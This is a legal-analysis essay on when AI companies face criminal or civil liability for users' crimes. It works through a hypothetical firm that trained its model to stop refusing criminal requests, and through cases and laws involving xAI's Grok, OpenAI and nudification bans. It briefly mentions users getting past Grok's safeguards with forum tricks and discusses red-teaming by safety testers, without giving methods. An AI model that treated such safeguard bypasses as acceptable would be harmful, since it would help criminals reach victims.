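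In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court applied the same approach to gun makers. Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers were supplying drug cartels. The Court accepted that they probably knew this, but Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale that they helped with. Without one, its claim about crime in general needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". The Court also gave little weight to the makers' failure to use serial numbers that criminals could not remove.

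Firm F could compare its missing exception to those serial numbers, but the comparison works better for a company that never built a safeguard. Firm F's starting model already refused 95% of criminal requests. By penalising refusals, the company was more like a gun maker that removes existing serial numbers because some buyers dislike them.

A supplier of a lawful product can still be convicted of conspiring with a buyer who uses it illegally. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had promoted bulk purchases with discounts and kept selling morphine to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond any lawful practice's needs. The company knew who was buying, and the size of his orders made his purpose obvious. An AI company could be in that position if one customer asked for thousands of fake bank messages and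 the sales team offered that customer a cheaper plan.

### *Cox v. Sony* and services tailored to unlawful use

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered whether the internet provider Cox was liable for its customers' illegal music sharing. Over about two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. According to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. All nine justices nevertheless agreed that Cox was not liable.

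Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner must prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, such as advertising the service for piracy, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service is "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses". A provider is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it.

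If courts applied the tailoring test to crime, Firm F's model would pass easily because people also use it for recipes and tax questions, though an app that only undressed strangers in photographs might fail. A prosecutor might try to apply the test to one part of the model instead of the whole. Thomas noted that his two categories track patent law, and in *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008) a patent appeals court refused to let a seller avoid liability by putting an infringing component inside a larger product with lawful uses. But a model has no separate fraud component, because fine-tuning changes numbers that also produce its lawful answers. The argument would work better against a distinct feature, such as an image-editing mode built to remove clothes.

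The labelling instruction could be evidence of inducement, though it is not inducement in itself, because users never see it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), on which Thomas relied, the Supreme Court treated file-sharing companies' internal messages as evidence of their unlawful purpose, whether or not the messages had reached users.

Only part of *Cox* should carry over to criminal law. Thomas was unwilling to expand a form of liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act, but section 2 is already in the criminal code. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that aiding and abetting is another basis for liability even in copyright cases. Prosecutors therefore shouldn't have to prove inducement or tailoring in every case.

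The rule that knowledge isn't enough is more likely to apply, because it is consistent with *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, and it would be strange to convict a company for a state of mind that wouldn't make it liable for damages. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) also cites *In re Aimster* (2003), in which a federal appeals court described aiding and abetting as the criminal counterpart of contributory infringement. The court said that a shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses doesn't abet prostitution, even if he knows which customers are prostitutes, but that the owner of a massage parlour does if he knows that his staff sell only sex.

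Sotomayor's reasoning is less favourable to AI companies. She agreed that Cox Communications was not liable, because the notices it received identified an internet connection but not the person using it, who might have been a relative or a neighbour. Firm F can have much better information, since users often type their plans into the chat and the company can usually link the chat to an account. She also wrote that someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may count as intending to help. A prosecutor could compare that person to a manager who read a customer's plan to defraud pensioners and left the account open.

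### The general-purpose tool defence

Firm F's best defence is that its model is a general-purpose tool with mostly lawful uses, and that nobody at the company had a particular crime in mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes this defence as strong under American law and explains it by comparing two prosecutions.

Backpage was a website that carried advertisements for prostitution. Prosecutors alleged that its staff removed explicit offers of sex for money while still publishing the advertisements, coached advertisers on avoiding its moderation, and capped the number of alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two executives pleaded guilty and a court convicted three more. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with continuing to carry drugs for illegal online pharmacies after officials had repeatedly warned it, but dropped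 the case four days into the trial.

Just Security attributes the difference between the FedEx and Backpage cases to how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the business was designed around crime. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, while Backpage gave advertisers help that only someone selling an illegal service would need. The comparison is limited because the government never explained why it dropped the FedEx charges.

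In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency software, but added that the law is neutral between technologies. This is prosecution policy, which another official could change.

AI companies already present themselves as toolmakers. After Florida sued OpenAI, KAFE, an American radio station, published a statement in which the company called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool used by hundreds of millions of people." Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI sued a Grok user in July 2026, alleging that he got around Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of minors. A Developpez.com article, *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, interprets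 the suit as xAI's attempt to present itself as a neutral toolmaker before victims sue. Even if that was the motive, a user who defeats a working safeguard is a good example of misuse that the company didn't want. The suit would help xAI much less if the safeguard was easy to bypass because of how xAI had trained the model.

### When the company rewards help with crime

An always-comply rule appears to fit the defence well because it treats criminals and other users alike. But if the model already refuses to help with crimes, adding the rule may help criminals much more than other users.

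Suppose Firm F's starting model receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are criminal. It refuses 95% of the criminal requests and, by mistake, 0.1% of the others:

refusals of criminal requests = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

refusals of lawful requests = 990,000 × 0.001 = 990

About 91% of the refusals concern crime, so a rule that penalises refusals mostly changes how the model responds to criminal requests. If the model instead wrongly refused 2% of lawful requests, it would make 19,800 mistaken refusals, and the share of refusals that concern crime would fall to 32%. Firm F could then say it was trying to fix a model that annoyed honest customers, but it would still have to explain why it didn't limit the rule to mistaken refusals.

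The defence is weaker still if the ranked pairs contain requests that anyone would recognise as criminal, such as a request for a message to trick a woman out of her password. When Firm F records the requested message as the better answer, it can no longer say that it built a neutral tool and criminals found a use for it, because it has trained the tool for that use. In the guide's terms, the help has become specific. According to Just Security, configuring a system to produce prohibited content more easily could show intent.

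But a contractor may have invented the request in the training data, in which case rewarding the answer helps no fraudster at that stage. The prosecutor then has to connect the training to a real user's later crime. Firm F can also say that it wanted the model to comply but did not want the fraud to succeed. An American court would take this distinction seriously, because *Taamneh* requires that the defendant tried to make the wrong succeed.

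The labelling instruction could undermine that distinction. If it told annotators to rank fake bank messages by how likely a victim would be to believe them, Firm F would have trained the model to deceive successfully, which is hard to separate from successful fraud. A management target for compliance with fraud requests would be further evidence. A prosecutor with both pieces of evidence and a real victim would have a plausible case of systemic assistance, even if Firm F did not know in advance who would commit the fraud. If the only evidence were the rule itself, the defence should succeed in a federal court.

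An American prosecutor might charge the company with its own reckless conduct, such as reckless homicide after a death, instead of complicity in the user's crime. The prosecutor would then not have to show that anyone wanted the crime to happen, but few such cases succeed. Just Security recounts that Indiana prosecuted Ford over three deaths in a Pinto fire, but a jury acquitted the company. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and charged the backup driver instead. The guide's example of a successful prosecution is *People v. Knoller* (2007), about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents and repeated warnings. To convict an AI company, a prosecutor would probably need similar evidence that it ignored warnings about a specific danger.

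### Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007

English law reaches further than American law here. Its traditional law of complicity requires an intention to assist or encourage, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* (2016). But the Serious Crime Act 2007 created three separate offences for doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, and these apply even if the user never commits the crime.

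Section 44 applies to a person who intends to encourage or assist an offence. Foreseeing that an act might assist one is not enough in itself. Firm F's manager would be at risk if she wanted the model to help fraudsters, for example because they bought expensive subscriptions.

Section 45 requires the person to believe, rather than intend, that an offence will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it. A manager who learns that a particular customer is about to defraud someone and keeps the model working for him might meet this requirement even if she disapproves of the fraud.

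Section 46 is the most important for AI companies. It covers an act capable of encouraging or assisting one or more of several offences. The person must believe that at least one of them will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist at least one, but needn't know which. In *R v Sadique* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld a man's conviction under this section for supplying chemicals that drug dealers mix with their products. Prosecutors didn't have to show whether he expected the dealers to supply class A or class B drugs.

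A manager who knows that Firm F's model will help with some frauds, thefts or harassment comes close to the wording of section 46. The manager must believe that a crime *will* happen, not just suspect that one *might*. With ten million conversations a year, at least one crime is practically certain, so anyone who had done the arithmetic would find it hard to deny believing this. The prosecutor would also need to list the offences in the indictment and address the fault they require, such as dishonesty for fraud.

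On this reading, section 46 would also cover makers of kitchen knives. A court might avoid that result by requiring a closer connection to identifiable offences. In *Sadique* the supplier dealt with a particular criminal trade, so the case doesn't settle how section 46 applies to a company that serves the general public.

Section 50 provides another defence. A defendant is not guilty if they prove that it was reasonable to act as they did in the circumstances they knew of or reasonably believed existed. The court considers the seriousness of the expected offences and the defendant's purpose, among other things. A knife maker would succeed, and so should an AI company that has trained its model to refuse recognisable crimes and knows that it will miss some. Firm F would struggle, because it penalised refusals when it could have kept nearly all of the model's lawful value for $300,000. Its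 defence would be much stronger if it had relied on a filter it had tested properly.

The Act can also apply to training done abroad if the defendant knows or believes that the expected crime might take place in England or Wales. Firm F itself could be guilty only if someone whose state of mind counts as the company's, such as a senior manager, held that belief.

### How other countries define the helper's state of mind

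In the table, Firm F's manager knows some users will commit fraud with the model's help, but doesn't want them to and cannot identify any of them.

| Rule | What the helper must have in mind | Likely result for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| US federal complicity | Intent to help the crime succeed | Not guilty |
| New York criminal facilitation | Belief that they are probably aiding a person who intends a crime | Probably not guilty, because she has no particular person in mind |
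| England, section 44 | Intention to encourage or assist | Not guilty |
| England, section 45 | Belief that an offence will be committed and that the act will assist it | Doubtful without a particular offence in mind |
| England, section 46 | Belief that one or more of several offences will be committed and that the act will assist | Possibly guilty, unless she acted reasonably |
| French complicity | Knowledge that the help facilitates an offence | Disputed |
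| Australian federal complicity | Intention to aid an offence, usually of the type committed | Probably not guilty |

In France, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps a person prepare or commit an offence, or who provokes it or gives instructions for it. The helper doesn't have to want the offence to happen. In 2021 France's highest criminal court applied this rule to Lafarge, a cement company that investigators suspected of paying the Islamic State to keep a Syrian factory open. The court held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity without sharing the killers' aims, if it knows that they are committing or about to commit such crimes and its help makes them easier. Lafarge's commercial motive therefore did not rule out complicity. The case differs from Firm F's because Lafarge was dealing with an identified group, while Firm F's manager has only a statistic.

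### The Paris investigation of X and xAI

The main criminal case over Grok is in Paris. *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026) reports that French authorities began investigating X in early 2025, after complaints from members of parliament. The investigation first concerned alleged manipulation of X's algorithms. On 2 January 2026, two members of parliament reported thousands of sexual deepfakes that Grok had made of people without their consent. Prosecutors added the images to the existing case, and the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

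French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February. By then the allegations also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he didn't appear.

On 7 May the Paris prosecutor announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) lists suspected offences including complicity in distributing child pornography, the creation of sexual deepfakes by Grok, abuse of algorithms and fraudulent handling of data. The prosecutor asked the judges to place xAI, X Corp, X.AI Holdings, Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, under formal investigation. In July 2025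 Musk had dismissed the original accusations as "politically motivated".

Formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. It requires serious or consistent evidence that the person probably took part in an offence. The judges can summon the people and companies concerned or, if they don't appear, issue a warrant that has the same effect.

The judges had apparently not granted the request by late August. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that, in a book due out on 2 September, Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

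xAI's labelling instructions could matter a good deal to the complicity allegation. If xAI knew that Grok was producing sexual images of children and continued to reward compliance with such requests, that would be evidence of knowing help. Dropping the rule about skipping sexual material is weaker evidence, because the change also covered lawful pornography. And X's role differs from Firm F's, since X runs the network on which the images spread. Prosecutors could try to prove complicity in distribution from how X handled illegal posts, without proving anything about how xAI trained Grok.

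### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for the shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting* (Caputo, 2026) describes the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and how many victims it takes to attract national media coverage. He also asked when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting, he asked how to switch off a shotgun's safety catch, and ChatGPT gave detailed instructions.

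*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on a state law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. In remarks quoted in Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, Uthmeier said that if a person had given the answers ChatGPT gave, prosecutors would charge that person with murder.

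That comparison leaves out intent, the hardest element. Florida's standard jury instruction on complicity requires a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A human adviser who gave the same answers without realising what the gunman planned would lack that intent, although by the last question most people would have been alarmed. ChatGPT is not a person, so the law cannot assess its intent, and prosecutors would need to show that somebody at OpenAI had the required intent. OpenAI's spokeswoman told Fortune (2026) that the company was not responsible for the shooting and had shared information with law enforcement.

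The case also differs from Firm F's because OpenAI's published rules have an exception for criminal requests. Most of the gunman's questions would be harmless coming from someone else, and the danger lay in the combination. Prosecutors would therefore have to argue about how OpenAI's model and monitoring handled context, which would fall far short of showing that the company rewarded help with murder.

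Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and "internal training materials" on users' threats to harm others or themselves, with the dates of any changes. They also requested its policies on reporting crimes to the police, organisational charts and a list of ChatGPT staff. "Training materials" probably means materials for training employees, but prosecutors could argue that it also covers labelling instructions for annotators. The published list of requests does not mention ranked pairs or refusal rates, which would be better evidence of what the model had learned. According to Caputo, Uthmeier wanted the names of those who designed and enforced the policies to establish "what people knew".

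Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a separate civil case on 1 June, and the state Attorney General's Office said then that the criminal investigation was continuing. According to State AG Report, Attorney General Uthmeier later widened that investigation after two University of South Florida doctoral students were killed, because the suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT in the days before.

On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reported that he was still looking into how far executives were involved and what "intentionality" lay behind the design of chatbots. The proposal would apply to any company with "practical control" over a system's design, training or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes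 fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office didn't release the full text, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove intent. Uthmeier may have proposed the law because he doubts that existing law is enough, or simply because he wants an easier case in future.

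Uthmeier had announced no charges against OpenAI by 29 September. That day, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) covered his latest move in the civil case and still described criminal charges only as "possible".

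## Laws against making or supplying the model itself

A newer kind of law forbids making, adapting or supplying a tool for certain harmful uses. Under such a law, a prosecutor or regulator can act against a company for what it built without showing that a user committed a crime, which complicity would require. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes this as a shift from punishing people who make or share fake nude images to restricting the tools they use.

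Four such provisions date from 2026. All concern sexual images, so suppose that Firm F's model can also create and edit images, and that Firm F trained it under the same always-comply rule.

| Law | Forbidden act | Mental element | Main defences | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child sexual abuse images (section 72) | Making or adapting a thing for use in creating the images, or possessing or supplying one | None stated for making or adapting | For suppliers and possessors, no knowledge and no cause to suspect; for anyone, acting to prevent or investigate crime | 5 years in prison, a fine or both | Not by late August 2026 |
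| UK, fake intimate images (section 99) | Making, adapting or supplying a thing for use in creating the images | Judged by what a reasonable person would think | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent; acting to prevent or investigate crime | 3 years in prison, a fine or both | Since 29 June 2026 |
| EU, both kinds of image | Marketing, putting into service or using a system that generates them | For providers, intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards, unless the images are the system's purpose; an adult's consent; some lawful uses, including testing | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Since 2 December 2026 |
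| Minnesota, fake nude images | Allowing a user to make them with a service one owns or controls | None stated | The service requires technical skill from the user | $500,000 for each access, download or use | Since 1 August 2026, but an appeals court paused it on 2 October |

### The two British offences

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 defines a "thing" to include a program, electronic information or a service. The definition therefore covers both downloadable models and online chatbots. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to or connived at it is also guilty. The 25 August 2026 version of the Act still listed the section as not in force.

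Section 72 doesn't specify what a person who makes or adapts the thing must have known. English courts presume that Parliament requires a guilty mind for a serious crime, as the House of Lords explained in *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), so they would probably read some mental element into the section. That element might be something less than intention. Section 77 of the same Act, on running internet services, expressly requires "the intention of facilitating" child sexual abuse, and a prosecutor could argue that Parliament deliberately left those words out of section 72.

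Section 99 concerns fake pictures that look like photographs of a real person in an intimate state. A company makes or adapts a thing to create such pictures if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that it does. The company's own view of its purpose doesn't settle the matter. This test greatly reduces the attribution problem in the scattered-knowledge version of Firm F's case, since the ignorance of the data manager, the engineer and the team leader would not be a defence in itself. To avoid liability, Firm F would have to prove that it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the model to create such pictures without consent.

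Section 99 came into force too late to cover the wave of images Grok generated around the start of 2026. But supplying a model is a separate act from making one, so a company that keeps offering an old model could commit the offence without retraining it.

### The EU's ban

The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The new text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers systems that generate either child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

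A provider breaks the rule if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider of a general-purpose system also breaks it if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical changes by the user, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

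The ban covers labelling instructions because it includes the word "training". The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, along with filters, data cleaning and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Firm F's order to mark refusals as failures is the opposite of refusal training. A regulator could use the order to show that the images were foreseeable and that a standard safeguard was missing.

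The regulation doesn't put a number on "reproducible". Suppose Firm F's model complies with 50% of requests for banned images, and that repeated attempts are independent. The chance that a user succeeds within three attempts is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

With an exception for criminal requests, the model complied about 0.3% of the time, so a user would need more than 200 attempts for an even chance of getting it to comply. Real users would probably need fewer, because they reword requests that fail. A company with millions of users might still need a filter in addition to the exception.

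The ban carries the AI Act's top tier of penalties (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), which for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and the banned practices had to stop by 2 December, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. By then, the European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland had opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexualised images.

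The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the EU ban through the wrong procedure, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. EDRi also complains that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge

Liability under Minnesota's law depends least on the company's conduct. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from using it to "allow a user" to nudify an image. Nudifying means altering an image to show an identifiable person with a realistic intimate part that the original did not show. The statute has no exception for consent and no defence for good safeguards. People in the pictures can also sue.

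The exemption for services that require a user's technical skill was presumably meant for ordinary photo editors. An AI company might argue that getting past its safeguards also takes skill, which would give it something close to a safeguards defence. But the skill has to be substantial and individual, and pasting in a trick from an online forum takes little skill of that kind.

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general in late July, days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad, content-based ban on speech, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI argued that the law could cover shirtless men, harmless pictures of people in swimwear and satire, such as an AI image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. It also objected to the size of the penalties:

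100,000 images × $500,000 = $50 billion

The US Justice Department filed a statement largely supporting xAI's free speech arguments. It relied on an executive order by President Trump that aims to restrict state regulation of AI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

Federal judge Donovan Frank nevertheless refused to block the law, denying xAI's emergency request on 31 July and its request for a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his reasons. xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law to challenge it, which "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". The balance of harms and the public interest favoured the state, and xAI did not dispute that the state had an interest in curbing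 such images. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by the time of the ruling.

MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) confirms that Frank left open whether the law violates the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution.

On 2 October, four weeks after the ruling, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, so it gives little indication of which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges. Other companies may still be subject to the law, because xAI originally asked for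 a bar on enforcement against xAI itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

### How strong are the free speech objections?

Minnesota argues that because xAI challenged the whole law before anyone enforced it, the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office also argues that any speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not xAI. That second argument may fail, because the US Supreme Court let booksellers rely on their customers' rights in *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988).

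xAI's point about shirtless men is better than it sounds. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the "breast of a human being", without limiting it to women. The missing exception for consent is a bigger problem, since a woman who asks an app to make a nude picture of herself has harmed nobody. The sumo example is weaker. The law covers only images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown, and many viewers would recognise a joke.

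The EU's ban is narrower. It exempts depictions made with consent, covers female breasts but not male ones, and excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. Minnesota could fix most of its law's overbreadth by copying those limits, and still stop the apps that worried its legislators.

### Is Firm F's model "adapted" for a crime?

Firm F took a model that refused most criminal requests and trained it to comply with everything. Under the two British offences, a court would have to decide whether this training adapted the model for use in creating illegal images.

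On a narrow reading, a company adapts a tool for a crime only if the crime was one of its aims. The words "for use" support this, since they usually describe a purpose. A locksmith who buys a faster key-cutting machine hasn't adapted his shop for burglary, even though burglars could also use the keys. The narrow reading also protects ordinary products. If suitability for a crime were enough, a student who adjusted a general image model to draw people more accurately might be committing an offence under section 72.

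On a broad reading, a company adapts a tool for a crime if it removes what stopped the tool from being used for that crime. Firm F's starting model may have been able to make the images, but it usually refused, so the training made it useful to an offender. Section 72 also covers things adapted for "facilitating" the creation of images, which makes the broad reading easier to defend.

The narrow reading seems more convincing for section 72. Otherwise someone who wrote an always-comply rule with recipes and tax questions in mind could be guilty of a child abuse offence. But an aim doesn't have to appear in the instruction. If the ranked pairs included requests for sexual images of children, and annotators followed the rule by preferring the answers that complied, Firm F would have trained its model to comply with those requests. If managers knew about those pairs and used them anyway, they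 could hardly deny that the crime was part of what they were training the model to do.

Section 99 makes such arguments harder, because a reasonable person would consider what Firm F did as well as what it wanted. Suppose its annotators ranked 40,000 pairs of edited pictures. If almost all the requests were for edits such as brighter skies, a reasonable person might think Firm F was careless but not that it had made a nudification tool. If 10,000 of the pairs came from requests to undress somebody, the same person would probably conclude that Firm F had adapted the model for that use, even if the instruction never mentioned nudity.

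Adding an exception takes little effort, so Firm F would then struggle to prove that it took all reasonable steps, unless it had relied on a properly tested filter. xAI told the appeals court that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. If British prosecutors charged xAI under section 99, the company would have to prove that those protections amounted to all reasonable steps.

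The EU and Minnesota laws do not use the word "adapted". Firm F could break the EU ban without intending its model to produce the images, because its training made them foreseeable. In Minnesota, even a company that had trained its model to refuse could be liable if a user generated one nudified picture with it, although a court could set a penalty far below the maximum.

### Safety testers

Testing whether a model will make illegal images requires asking it for them, and if it complies, the tester may have committed a crime. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a warning in the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations face "significant legal jeopardy" for this reason. A company that builds a helpful-only image model takes a further risk, because deliberately removing the refusals could, on the broad reading, count as adapting the model.

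The British government responded with a legal defence for authorised people who test models. Ministers would create it by regulations, under a power that replaced a narrower one in the bill, according to a UK Parliament memorandum. The defence would cover tests for extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Technology companies and child safety charities could then check models before release, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

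An independent researcher without authorisation would have to rely on the general defence of acting to prevent crime, and would have to prove it. Section 72 also gives suppliers a reason not to test their models. A supplier has a defence if it had no cause to suspect what its model was, and a bad test result would give it cause. Section 99 gives companies a reason to test, because a company that never tested its model would struggle to prove that it took all reasonable steps.

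The EU's ban applies to marketing and using a system, not to developing one. Its preamble also treats red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) as a legitimate use of a system that can generate child sexual abuse material, but that protection depends on each country's own defences. For intimate images of adults, testers can stay outside the ban by using photographs of volunteers who have explicitly consented.

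A volunteer's consent doesn't protect a company under Minnesota's law, which also has no defence for testing. The company could argue that its own staff are not "users", but outside testers probably are. Testers could still use pictures of invented people, because the law protects only identifiable individuals.

### Crimes that these laws leave out

None of the four provisions covers the fake bank message, or help with explosives or stalking. Britain has older offences that cover tools for a few other crimes. Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 punishes anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in connection with fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence for hacking tools.

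Because the Fraud Act specifies the mental element, an always-comply rule would not be enough to convict Firm F. The informed manager is at greater risk of conviction, because she knew that annotators were rewarding fake bank messages and let them continue. She could reply that she knew the model would help some fraudsters, but did not know that anyone had adapted it for fraud. For most other criminal requests, prosecutors would have to rely on complicity or the company's own recklessness, and victims would have to sue.

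## Civil claims by victims and states

Victims can sue even if prosecutors don't bring charges. They usually have to show only that their case is more likely true than not, and some claims don't depend on what anyone at the company knew. States can also sue under laws that protect consumers from deception.

The suits over Grok use all the main kinds of claim. Their chief defendant was called xAI when they began. It joined Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. It is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

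| Claim | What the claimant must show | Does the company's knowledge matter? | What a labelling instruction could help to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that the failure caused | Only what a reasonable company would have foreseen | The company passed up a cheap precaution |
| Defective design | A product with an unsafe design, and harm that the design caused | Usually not | A safer design was available |
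| Federal claim over child abuse images | The company knowingly made, distributed or possessed an illegal image of the claimant, who suffered injury | Yes | The company knew what it was training the model to make |
| Consumer protection | A misleading statement or unfair practice in dealings with consumers | Often only for higher penalties | A public promise about safety was false |

### Negligence and *Doe v. X.AI*

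On 23 January 2026, a South Carolina woman filed *Doe v. X.AI*, a proposed class action, in a federal court in California. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, 2026), she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She alleges that X did not remove the picture until the third day, that more than 100 people saw it, and that she lost about five hours of paid work.

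Doe had not asked Grok for anything, so she has to show that xAI owed her a duty of care. Under *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California courts weigh factors including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how burdensome a duty would be. She alleges that before xAI connected Grok's image tools to X, it knew or should have known that people were using X to share sexual deepfakes.

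To show that xAI was careless, she lists precautions that she says other AI companies take: removing sexual images from training data, hiring outsiders to attack the model before release, blocking suspicious requests and checking finished images before users see them. She alleges that xAI failed to use these methods properly and should also have stopped Grok from posting such pictures in public.

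Firm F's labelling instruction would easily support a claim like this, because it lacked an exception for criminal requests, a precaution far less burdensome than the harm it would have prevented. But that exception might not have protected Doe. A fake picture of an adult in a bikini is not clearly illegal in many places, so an annotator could have followed the exception and still preferred the edit. Reasonable care can also require a company to refuse some lawful requests.

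The kind of harm may be a bigger obstacle. American courts readily compensate physical injuries but restrict negligence claims for distress or lost money alone, and Doe's main loss is distress. The woman who gave her password in response to the fake bank message would have a similar problem because she lost only money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from a careless gas company. If a stalker physically injured a woman with the model's help, she would have a simpler claim against Firm F.

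### Defective design

A design claim is about the product, so it can succeed without proof of what the company knew. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to win. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that its design caused the injury, in which case the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

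In the scattered-knowledge version of Firm F's case, nobody at the firm knew that the model would help with fraud. That is a good defense to most criminal charges, but not to a design claim.

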